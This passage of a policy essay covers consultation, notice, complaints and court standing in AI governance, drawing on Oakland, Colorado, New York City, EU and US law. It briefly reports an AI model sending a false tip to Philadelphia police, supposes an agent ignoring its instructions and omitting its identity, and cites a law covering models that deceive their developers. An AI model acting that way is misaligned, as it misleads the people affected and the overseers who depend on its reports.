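Oakland, California, has stronger rules. Its police cannot acquire surveillance technology unless the city council approves it. The council must first consider the advice of a separate Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. The police must also report on the technology every year. Pandey and Saxena credit four features of this arrangement: the law already allows a refusal when a consultation begins, the reviewers are independent of the police, the police have to make the case for the technology, and the checks continue after approval.

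Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the city had withheld documents from it. The commission also only advises the council, which makes the final decision, so residents still depend on elected politicians to reject a system.

Pandey and Saxena conclude that consultation constrains an institution only when people outside it have legal authority over it. However, they mostly compare legal texts and official records, and do not count how many systems each city stopped or changed. Their conclusion also seems a little too narrow, because San José changed course under pressure from a newspaper, without any legal order. But few pilots get prominent news coverage, so legal authority is a more dependable form of outside pressure than the press.

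### A ledger for participation

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that would make it easier to see whether anyone had acted on a comment. Computers can read the ledger, and outsiders can audit it. The entry for each contribution records how the organisers recruited the person, what the person consented to and how much they were paid. When developers change the system, they link the change to the contributions that led to it and add a test that compares how the system behaves before and after.

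Suppose a city uses an image generator to show residents possible designs for a square, and someone notices that the pictures leave out wheelchair-accessible paths. The developers turn the complaint into a test with a set of prompts and a guide for scoring the pictures. They fix the problem and repeat the test on every new version. If an update brings the problem back, a community representative can use a "capability voucher" to pause the image generator until the developers fix the problem again. The people who contributed the test can earn credits when it catches a fault, and the city could convert these into pay.

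Mushkani examined documents from four urban planning projects that had involved the public. Only one clearly stated how it compensated participants, and none fully recorded which contributions led to which changes. The ledger would fill these gaps, but nobody has tried it in a live public service. So far, Mushkani has only checked that sample entries fit the data format.

Pandey and Saxena's argument points to a problem that better records cannot solve. A complaint about wheelchair paths can become a test that the system passes or fails, but the demand "Do not score families" cannot, because every version of the system would fail. The voucher could give people real power, but only if the organisation agrees to honour it or is required to by law or contract. Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger is not a legal instrument and that organisations might fill in its fields for show.

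The ledger could still be useful alongside a law like Oakland's. If a city required a complete ledger before approving a system, its volunteer reviewers would not have to chase departments for basic records. They could also search for comments that led to no change and ask why.

### A worked example: software to detect benefit fraud

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and wants to buy software that picks out claims for fraud investigation. The numbers in this example are invented.

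The city first has to decide what to include in "the system". What happens to a family depends on the software, the cutoff score, the caseworker who reads the family's score, and whether the city stops payments during an investigation. Reisman and colleagues recommend including the human factors. A study that Pandey and Saxena cite found that in Allegheny, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often calls led to an investigation. Staff reduced it to 9%. Assessing only the software would be quicker, but it would have missed the staff's effect there.

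The city also has to choose when to consult people. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a guide for city staff, recommends consulting them as early as possible. At that stage, claimants can still suggest a clearer application form instead of fraud software. But they don't have a product to judge yet, so the city plans two sessions, one before it asks for bids and one after a bidder has tested its software.

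For the test, the bidder runs its software on 4,000 claims that the city had picked at random and checked by hand the year before. The software flags 200 of them. The city had overpaid 50 of these households and paid the other 150 correctly. At that rate, the software would flag 2,000 of the city's 40,000 households, and 1,500 of those would face an investigation even though the city had paid them correctly. Households with irregular wages make up 10% of the claims but 40% of the flags.

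To find participants, the city could write to randomly chosen claimants or go through community organisations. Letters can reach people whom no organisation knows, but most recipients will ignore them. Organisations can bring in claimants who trust them and have been through an investigation, but their staff may end up speaking for the claimants, as service providers did in Allegheny.

The city recruits 48 people by sending 600 letters and another 42 through five organisations. If a problem affects 5% of claimants, a truly random group of 48 has a 91% chance of including at least one person with that problem. For a problem that affects 1%, the chance is only 38%, so the organisations are particularly useful for finding people with rare problems.

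The toolkit also recommends interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a payment to each organisation. At $50 per person for each session, the gift cards cost $9,000. Without them, the city would hear less from people who cannot afford to give up an evening's work. Ninety people are only about 0.2% of the households on benefit, and they chose to come, so the city cannot treat their views as a poll. Their views are mainly useful for finding problems the city has missed.

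Participants need enough information to judge the system. The toolkit suggests a 90-minute introduction to AI, followed by a separate discussion of the system. The introduction may help people who find the subject intimidating, but it takes up half the time. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* found in its pilots that people could challenge a system's premise and foresee its effects without technical expertise. The city might therefore keep the introduction short and show people anonymised examples of claims that the software flagged wrongly. The vendor may call these examples trade secrets, so before signing a contract, the city should settle whether it can show them.

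After the consultation, city staff have to record what people said. A short summary is easier for councillors to read, but it can turn a strong objection into a vague "concern". The city could publish both a summary and the objections in people's own words, with names removed. It should be especially careful to record objections to buying the software at all. If the city's report gives only the number of meetings and the attendance, readers cannot tell whether anyone objected.

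Replying to every person separately would take a lot of staff time, so the city groups similar objections and publishes one answer to each:

| Objection | People who raised it | The city's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Payments should continue during an investigation | 44 | Agreed |
| The software flags people with irregular wages | 31 | Use average income over six months and repeat the test |
| The letter is frightening and only in English | 27 | Rewrite and translate it |
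| The city should not buy the software | 12 | The council will vote on this and publish its reasons |

In the second test, the software flags 140 of the 4,000 claims, and the city had overpaid 49 of them. Across the city, 910 households would face an unnecessary investigation, down from 1,500, and the software would find almost as many overpayments as before.

After a city consults people about software for its benefits department, someone has to decide whether the software is good enough to deploy. The department knows the subject best and could decide quickly, but it wanted the software in the first place. A council vote takes longer and party politics may decide it, but the council can reject the software. Giving the people consulted a veto would protect claimants most, but nobody elected those people, and other residents have an interest in how the city spends its money.

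In this case the council decides, and the choice is difficult. The software's flags are right 35% of the time and caseworkers' own suspicions 30%, but with only 140 flags the difference could easily be chance. The council could reasonably refuse the software or approve a one-year trial. If the city had signed the contract before the first session, both options would have been much more expensive, and the city should have told participants so in the invitation.

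If the council approves the software, the city also needs a rule for when to consult people again. A fixed schedule is simple but can miss updates between consultations, while Article 27 lets the deployer judge when something relevant has changed. The city could instead rerun its test after every update, at little cost, using a fresh sample of claims each year. It could then promise to invite claimants back whenever the share of wrong flags rises above the level the council approved.

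## Telling people about a system and taking their complaints

Even after consulting claimants and improving its fraud software, the invented city would still investigate 910 households that it had paid correctly. Each household needs to know that software selected its claim, and it needs an office that can correct the mistake. Notice and complaint work as one procedure, because a household won't complain about a system it has never heard of and gains little from a notice if it has nowhere to complain.

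People drop out at each step. Suppose screening software wrongly rejects 1,000 rental applicants in a year. If 200 of them learn that software was involved, 20 of those complain, and only five of the complaints reach the regulator, an official there may conclude that the software works well.

### When people find out

A public register is a list of the AI systems a government runs. New York City publishes one every year under its Local Law 35, and a city spokesperson said the March 2026 edition listed a record number of tools. But the city relies on its agencies to report what they use, according to the magazine City & State New York (2026), so a tool an agency overlooks will not appear.

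Registers mostly help journalists, researchers and campaigners. A benefit claimant is unlikely to search one before she applies. Gaikwad and colleagues call it "visibility-first governance" when a state makes agencies list their AI systems before it gives people a binding way to challenge them. They found this pattern in North Carolina and cite a study that made a similar criticism of Canada's federal register.

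Notice before use reaches people when they apply for something, so they can ask for a different procedure or at least keep a record. But nothing has gone wrong yet, so they have little reason to read the notice, and someone who needs a job can rarely withdraw. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, by two employment lawyers (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), describes how such duties can be weakened or delayed. Connecticut will require employers to name the tool and its data sources from October 2027, but lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to make employers give the core reasons for a rejection. Illinois has made it a civil rights violation not to tell employees about AI, but in June 2026 it postponed the rules on what the notice must contain.

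People have a reason to read an explanation when it comes after a decision about them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects her. She has to ask the deployer for the explanation, so she first needs to know the system was used, and a separate article requires deployers to tell people this. Both rights will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply. Even then, they may not cover most private tenant screening.

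European data protection law already requires an explanation for some fully automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had applied in a way the customer could understand, and that providing a formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court had to weigh the claim.

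Being told about an incident afterwards matters most to people who had no dealings with the AI system. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that suffers a data breach must tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but that duty does not include telling the victims.

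The false tip that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 shows why telling people about a system matters. The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done little damage, but the police depended on Anthropic to tell them that an AI model had sent it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

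A reporting deadline would solve only part of this problem, because deadlines normally run from the day the company discovers the incident. To speed up discovery, a law could require companies to log everything their agents send to outsiders and check the logs within days. It could also require agents to identify themselves and give a contact address, so that recipients could report the problem. But an agent that is ignoring its instructions might leave the address out, so the logs would be more dependable.

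### A rejected tenant in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* combines notice, explanation and review in one law. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers software that materially influences decisions about housing, jobs, education, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services, with some exemptions.

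Suppose a landlord rejects a rental applicant partly because of a screening score. The procedure would go like this:

1. Before using the score, the landlord has to tell her about the software. A prominent link near the online application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the landlord has to describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and explain her rights.
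3. She can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.
4. She can ask the landlord to correct false data, such as an eviction that belongs to someone with the same name. She has no right to a correction of the score itself.
5. She can ask for a human to review and reconsider the rejection, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law requires the human reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the relevant evidence, and not to default to the score. But the landlord can argue that such a review would cost too much, and doesn't have to keep the flat empty in the meantime. If the explanation arrives on day 30, the applicant may get her record corrected too late for this flat, though in time for her next application.

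Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so people cannot sue under the law themselves. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a landlord 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. The law does not require the attorney general to investigate or answer an individual complaint. It provides $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

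The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and said it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least a year before the duties apply. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The office's promise could matter a great deal to the rejected tenant, because a landlord who forgets to send explanations has broken the law, but perhaps not egregiously or intentionally.

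The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention. A city could argue that this exclusion covers software for detecting benefit fraud, even though a mistaken investigation can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence of what happens when a law relies on notices and complaints. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city has had to pay an independent auditor to check the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell each candidate about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

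The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By a common rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants closer examination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a very low one, although other discrimination laws might.

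In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. Wright, Muenster and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer. On average, they clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding either.

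The other employers may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these things. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one is subject to the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

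Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, has decided that the law does not apply, or uses no such tool. The study also had limits. Many of the employers were sampled because they had hired Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices emailed to applicants. But a later search also found few audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found one for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

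The published audits mostly looked good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason not to publish it, since a rejected candidate could use it in a discrimination suit. Candidates who did find a notice could do little with it. Employers must offer an alternative selection procedure only if another law requires one, for instance for a disabled applicant, so opting out may mean not applying.

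In September 2024, the city said it had received no complaints under the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 examined how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints in that period.

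The auditors also tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, 12 times. Operators sent three callers to the right department and eight to the state labor department, and told one to complain to the employer. With only 12 calls, the true share of callers sent to the right department could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%, but even 57% would be poor.

Misrouted calls probably explain only part of why there were so few complaints. If a quarter of callers got through, two complaints would suggest about eight attempts in two years, which is still few for a city with millions of workers. Most rejected candidates presumably did not know that a tool had scored them or that they could complain about it.

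The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Researchers and campaigners had already identified these companies as having published an audit, so the department had checked employers that were making some effort to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

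The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complaining and better tracking. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. These refusals are hard to defend, because when most test calls are misrouted and outsiders cannot tell who the law covers, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that employers are obeying it.

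Enforcement may now be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and is paying particular attention to algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale is a law firm that advises companies on legal risks like this, so it has some reason to emphasise them.

Other regulators could avoid some of these problems cheaply. They could make test calls to their own complaints lines every few months, require employers to send their audits to one public website, and inspect some employers at random, including those that say they have no such tool. The definition in Colorado's law also leaves employers less room to argue that the law doesn't apply to them, because it covers a score that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it.

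### Complaints under the AI Act and data protection law

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The complainant doesn't have to be a user or a victim, so a tenants' union could complain about software that scores its members.

Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account in their market surveillance and to handle them under their own procedures. It does not give the complainant a right to an investigation or a decision.

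Some complaints go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. In 2026 it opened an online complaints form. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the form covers, with some exceptions, systems built by the same company as the underlying model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Someone defamed by a chatbot whose maker also built the model could use the form if she could point to a breach of the AI Act, but complaints about a small company's hiring software would normally have to go to a national authority.

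People complaining to the AI Office fill in a form with their name, contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. The European Commission says it will tell people if their complaint is outside the AI Office's remit and may, with their consent, pass it to another authority. Having to give a name could deter some people, such as an employee complaining about her employer's software. A separate channel accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to AI companies.

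The form also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. These include documenting the model, publishing a summary of its training data and, for the most advanced models, assessing and reducing serious risks to the public. Downstream providers, which build their own products on such a model, have a separate channel for complaints about these duties. Their complaints may be better informed because they often know more about the model. But a person harmed by a model can use neither channel to complain that its maker neglected the duty to reduce serious risks, even though that duty exists to protect the public. She can still write to the AI Office, which may investigate on its own initiative.

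Article 77 of the AI Act gives some indirect help by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain the documents the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough to show whether a system has violated someone's rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test. An equality body that took up a rejected job applicant's case could therefore demand records that the applicant could not demand herself under this article.

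European data protection law gives complainants stronger rights against the regulator:

| | AI Act | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | The person whose data is at issue, or an organisation acting for her |
| What the authority must do | Take the complaint into account | Investigate as far as appropriate and tell her the outcome |
| If it does not respond | The Act provides no specific remedy | She can go to court if she hears nothing for three months |

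A complainant can also challenge the data protection authority's decision in court. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that judges must review the decision in full, not just check that the authority followed proper procedure. But in 2024 it ruled that an authority does not have to impose a fine or another penalty every time it finds a violation.

Data protection law also protects people who have never used a system, if it uses their personal data. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. In April the authority set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to give non-users an easy way to object to the use of their data for training. It also had to let people correct false statements about them, or have the statements deleted if correction was technically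 impossible, and to run a media campaign to tell the public about its use of their data.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with an online form that let people in Europe object to training on their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT. OpenAI offered to delete inaccurate information but said that correcting it was technically impossible for now. The authority got this channel for non-users in about a month because it could keep the product off the market until OpenAI provided one. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

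An individual complaint usually has much less force. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and its answer falsely stated that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen found out about the false story only because he asked, and he might never have learned of it if a neighbour had asked instead.

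By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the information and change the model. Such cases can move slowly. noyb filed an earlier complaint, about a wrong date of birth, in Austria in April 2024. It reached the Irish authority, which supervises OpenAI's European business, in September, and the Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

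### Complaints about a pattern

A rejected applicant can't easily tell whether software made a single mistake or treats a whole group badly. In Britain, approved organisations can raise the wider problem through a super-complaint. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, consumer organisations such as Which? and Citizens Advice can complain to the competition regulator about a feature of a market that appears to be significantly harming consumers. The regulator must publish a response with reasons within 90 days.

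In 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones, at a cost of about £4 billion a year across five markets. The competition regulator agreed that the problem was serious and recommended changes. The financial regulator, which had been investigating insurance prices separately, later banned the practice for home and motor insurance. Few customers could have shown by themselves that they were paying more than new customers, because they did not know what other people paid. Applicants scored by screening software have much the same difficulty, because they do not know how other applicants were scored.

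Super-complaints can also help people who are afraid to come forward. In 2018 the civil liberties group Liberty and the women's organisation Southall Black Sisters complained that police were passing victims' details to immigration officials. The policing watchdogs took two years to respond, but they concluded that the practice was harming victims. They recommended that police stop giving immigration officials information about domestic abuse victims whose immigration status is insecure. The government did not accept a complete ban.

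The UK's Online Safety Act extends the idea to online services. Eligible organisations can complain to the regulator, Ofcom, about significant harm to users or to "members of the public". This could include people who appear in generated images on a platform they have never joined. Ofcom accepts a complaint about a single service only if the matter is particularly important or affects a large number of people. The Act doesn't cover tenant screening or hiring software, so a regulator for those systems would need similar powers.

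The main weakness is that affected people have to persuade an approved organisation to take up their problem. Strict eligibility rules keep out frivolous complaints and industry front groups, but they can exclude a new tenants' group that knows the problem well. A regulator could approve established organisations in advance and let others apply for approval to bring a particular complaint.

### Reporting a frontier AI incident in California

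California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents". Members of the public don't need an account with the company or proof that the incident harmed them.

But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false police tip that goes to spam, a defamatory answer or a sexualised image would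 not normally qualify.

A public report should include the date, a short description and why the event qualifies as an incident. Outsiders will often struggle to explain why it qualifies, because they may see that an AI agent has attacked their computers but be unable to tell which model it used or whether the developer had lost control of it. Developers have the logs, and must normally report an incident within 15 days of discovering it.

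Reports could help the state notice a dangerous model, but the law does not promise the people who send them any reply or remedy, so an injured person would have to look elsewhere for help. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. This secrecy may encourage developers to report candidly, but other victims of the same incident may not hear about it.

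### Removing an image on request

The US Take It Down Act lets people have intimate images of themselves removed from online platforms without first proving their case to a regulator. Since 19 May 2026, it has applied to platforms that host content from the public, and it covers images published without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, says that the person shown did not consent and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and delete identical copies.

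A woman shown in an image can ask a platform to remove it without being a customer of the platform or knowing which AI program made the image. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a platform that ignores valid requests, but the law does not let her sue the platform for failing to remove an image. The short deadline for removal suits the harm, because an image can spread widely before a regulator has opened a case.

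The same speed creates a risk of mistakes. The Act gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal, and it protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. Civil liberties groups warned that people could use false requests to censor journalism or lawful pornography. A right to contest removals while the image stays down would reduce this risk with little harm to genuine victims.

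The Act covers only nudity and sexually explicit images, so a generated picture of a woman in a bikini would probably not qualify, however humiliating she found it. It also applies to the platform that hosts the image, and the company whose AI program made it may not count as one. A victim has to find an image before she can ask for its removal, and someone can generate a slightly different one the next day.

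## Who may go to court

Colorado's attorney general does not have to answer a rejected tenant's complaint. A judge normally has to rule on a lawsuit, but only if the person who brings it has standing. Standing is the right to have a court hear a case, and it depends on the person's stake in the dispute. It is different from a cause of action, which is a legal ground for claiming a remedy. A woman shown in a sexualised image has an obvious stake in its removal, but the Take It Down Act gives her no cause of action against a platform that leaves it up. Other people have a cause of action under a statute, but a federal court will not hear their case because they lack standing.

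### Injury, cause and remedy

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that anyone who sues must show three things:

1. She has suffered an injury in fact, or soon will. The injury must be concrete, personal to her, and actual or imminent.
2. The defendant caused it or is likely to cause it.
3. A ruling in her favour would probably put it right, which lawyers call redress.

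General allegations are enough at the start of a case, but she needs evidence for all three by the time of a trial.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) is the standard statement of these requirements. Federal agencies had to consult the Secretary of the Interior before funding projects that might threaten endangered species. A new rule dropped this duty for projects abroad, and conservation groups sued. One member had been to Egypt and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile, whose habitat was at risk from work on a dam. Another had visited Sri Lanka and hoped to see its elephants, but she answered "Not next year, I will say" when a lawyer asked about her plans.

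The Court held that these "some day" intentions did not make the injury imminent. Four justices added that winning would not have helped the two women, because the agencies paying for the projects were not defendants and one of those agencies had provided less than 10% of the funding for the Sri Lankan project. Justice Kennedy agreed that the groups lacked standing, but conceded that it might seem trivial to make the women buy plane tickets first.

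The Court was more generous in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste plant in South Carolina and broke the mercury limit in its permit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proof of harm to the river. But people who lived nearby said they had stopped fishing and swimming there because they feared the pollution. The Court held that this was enough, because plaintiffs have to show injury to themselves, not to the river. It also held that fines paid to the government could give the neighbours redress by discouraging Laidlaw from breaking the limit again.

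In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. These gases cause harm across the whole world, and the state was losing coastal land to the rising sea. The agency argued that American cars contributed too little for its decision to matter. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Massachusetts had standing, because slowing the damage slightly would still be a form of redress. But the majority gave states "special solicitude", and a private person worried about AI cannot count on the same treatment.

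Causation is often the hardest of the three requirements for people affected by how the government regulates somebody else. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug. They argued that more patients would come to them with complications, which would take up their time and might force them to act against their consciences.

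The Court unanimously ruled that the doctors lacked standing. Federal law already let them refuse to take part in abortions, and they had no good evidence of extra costs. The Court also thought the chain of causes was too long. By the doctors' reasoning, an emergency room doctor could challenge a rise in the speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour because she might have to treat more crash victims.

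Someone who sues a regulator for being too lenient with an AI company has a similar difficulty. The harm depends on what the company and its users do next, so she has to show that they will react in predictable ways. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of California's rules on electric cars because, without the rules, carmakers would probably sell more petrol cars and drivers would buy more fuel. Tenants could likewise argue that landlords will follow a screening score if the government approves it, particularly if the tenants have records of landlords doing so.

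Standing is usually easier to show in a suit against the company itself over harm that has already happened. The estate of the woman whose son killed her can point to her death as a concrete injury, but it still has to connect the death to ChatGPT and find a cause of action against OpenAI.

### False records that nobody has read

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a people-search website published a profile of Thomas Robins that wrongly described him as married, well off and employed, with a graduate degree. He was looking for work and said the errors hurt his chances. A federal law on credit reports let him sue, but the Supreme Court held that breaking such a law does not automatically cause a concrete injury. Its example was a wrong zip code, which would be unlikely to harm anyone. The Court sent the case back, and the appeals court found the errors about Robins serious enough for him to sue.

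The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this rule to thousands of people at once. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold businesses a check that compared only their customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because the check had flagged him, so his wife bought the car in her own name.

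Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, whose files carried such an alert. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its files. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million, or roughly $4,900 per person.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the inaccurate files. It reasoned that an injury needs a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. The Court considered telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist close enough to defamation, but it compared an alert that stays in a company's files to an insulting letter that is never sent.

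The 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion might send out their alerts later. The Court replied that a risk of harm can justify an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) if the harm is imminent and substantial. A risk alone does not normally justify damages, so a woman who gets home safely after driving just ahead of a reckless driver has nothing to claim for.

Now suppose an AI vendor wrongly labels 10,000 people as having been evicted and sends 2,000 of the labels to landlords. The numbers are invented. If a statute allowed $1,000 for each false label, the vendor would owe $10 million on paper but no more than about $2 million in federal court. It could be slightly less, depending on what the landlords did with the labels:

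| What happened to the label | People | Standing to claim damages |
|---|---|---|
| A leasing agent read it | 1,400 | Yes, even if the agent accepted the applicant |
| The landlord's software used it to reject the applicant, and nobody read it | 450 | Probably, because the applicant lost the flat |
| The landlord's software received it but accepted the applicant, and nobody read it | 150 | Doubtful |
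| The vendor never sent it | 8,000 | No, unless it harmed the person in some other way |

It is doubtful whether the 150 could sue, because of a footnote in *TransUnion*. The Court wrote there that defamation generally requires evidence that someone read a document, not merely that a company processed it. It was discussing TransUnion's own staff and the printers of its letters, so a judge could treat a landlord's software differently. In *Paulette Barclift v. Keystone Credit Services LLC* (2024), the Third Circuit held that a woman did not have standing merely because a debt collector had sent her details to the company that printed and posted its letters. An AI vendor that stores its labels with a cloud company has probably not sent them to anyone in the legal sense either.

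Some of the 8,000 could still ask for an injunction. A woman about to apply for a flat faces a fairly immediate danger if the landlord buys this vendor's reports. But she can only ask if she knows about the label. The Court left open whether the distress of knowing about a false record could be an injury, and noted that the 6,332 had not shown they knew about theirs. A vendor that keeps its labels secret is therefore less likely to face these claims, which is another reason for requiring notice.

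### Rejected applicants, unread outputs and raised risks

A rejected rental applicant has one of the clearest injuries, because she has lost a flat. If she sues the software vendor, it will probably argue that the landlord made the decision. She can answer with evidence that the landlord rejects everyone below a certain score. At this stage she does not have to prove that the software broke the law.

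Someone who never applies because she expects a rejection is in a weaker position. In February 2026 a federal court in New York dismissed a suit by a woman who said that two credit agencies had recorded a defaulted student loan she never took out. She had not applied for credit because she thought it would be futile. According to the law firm Orrick's *Judge dismisses FCRA credit reporting dispute, rejects 'futility exception'* (2026), the court ruled that a record nobody else had seen caused no concrete harm. This is hard to reconcile with *Laidlaw*, where people had standing because they stayed away from a river. A person in her position may have to apply, perhaps pay a fee, and be rejected before she can sue.

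It can also be hard to sue over a false chatbot answer that only its subject has seen. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for instance, found ChatGPT's false murder story by asking about himself. In a US federal court, he would have trouble claiming damages for harm to his reputation unless he could show that someone else had read the story. The chatbot's maker may have logs that would show whether anyone had, but he would normally have to get his case past the first stage before he could demand them.

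Lawsuits over a raised risk of harm are mostly about stolen data. In a 2026 case over a data breach, a court dismissed a man's claim that he faced a "significant risk of identity theft" because he had not plausibly alleged any misuse of the data. According to Orrick (2026), the court wanted specific evidence, such as the data appearing for sale on a criminal marketplace. Even actual harm may not be enough if the victim cannot trace it to the breach. In a Maryland case against a health technology company, six of the 17 named plaintiffs described specific harms, but none tied them closely enough to the breach, according to Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026).

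Spending money to avoid a risk can help establish standing to sue. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), farmers had standing to challenge the approval of genetically modified alfalfa because they had to take costly steps to protect their own crops from contamination. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists had spent money to avoid government surveillance, but the Court considered the surveillance too speculative and held that they could not "manufacture" standing this way. A voice actor who pays for a service to find AI copies of her voice is in a position closer to the farmers' if AI copies of similar actors' voices are already circulating.

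Federal judges have applied the same rules to AI companies:

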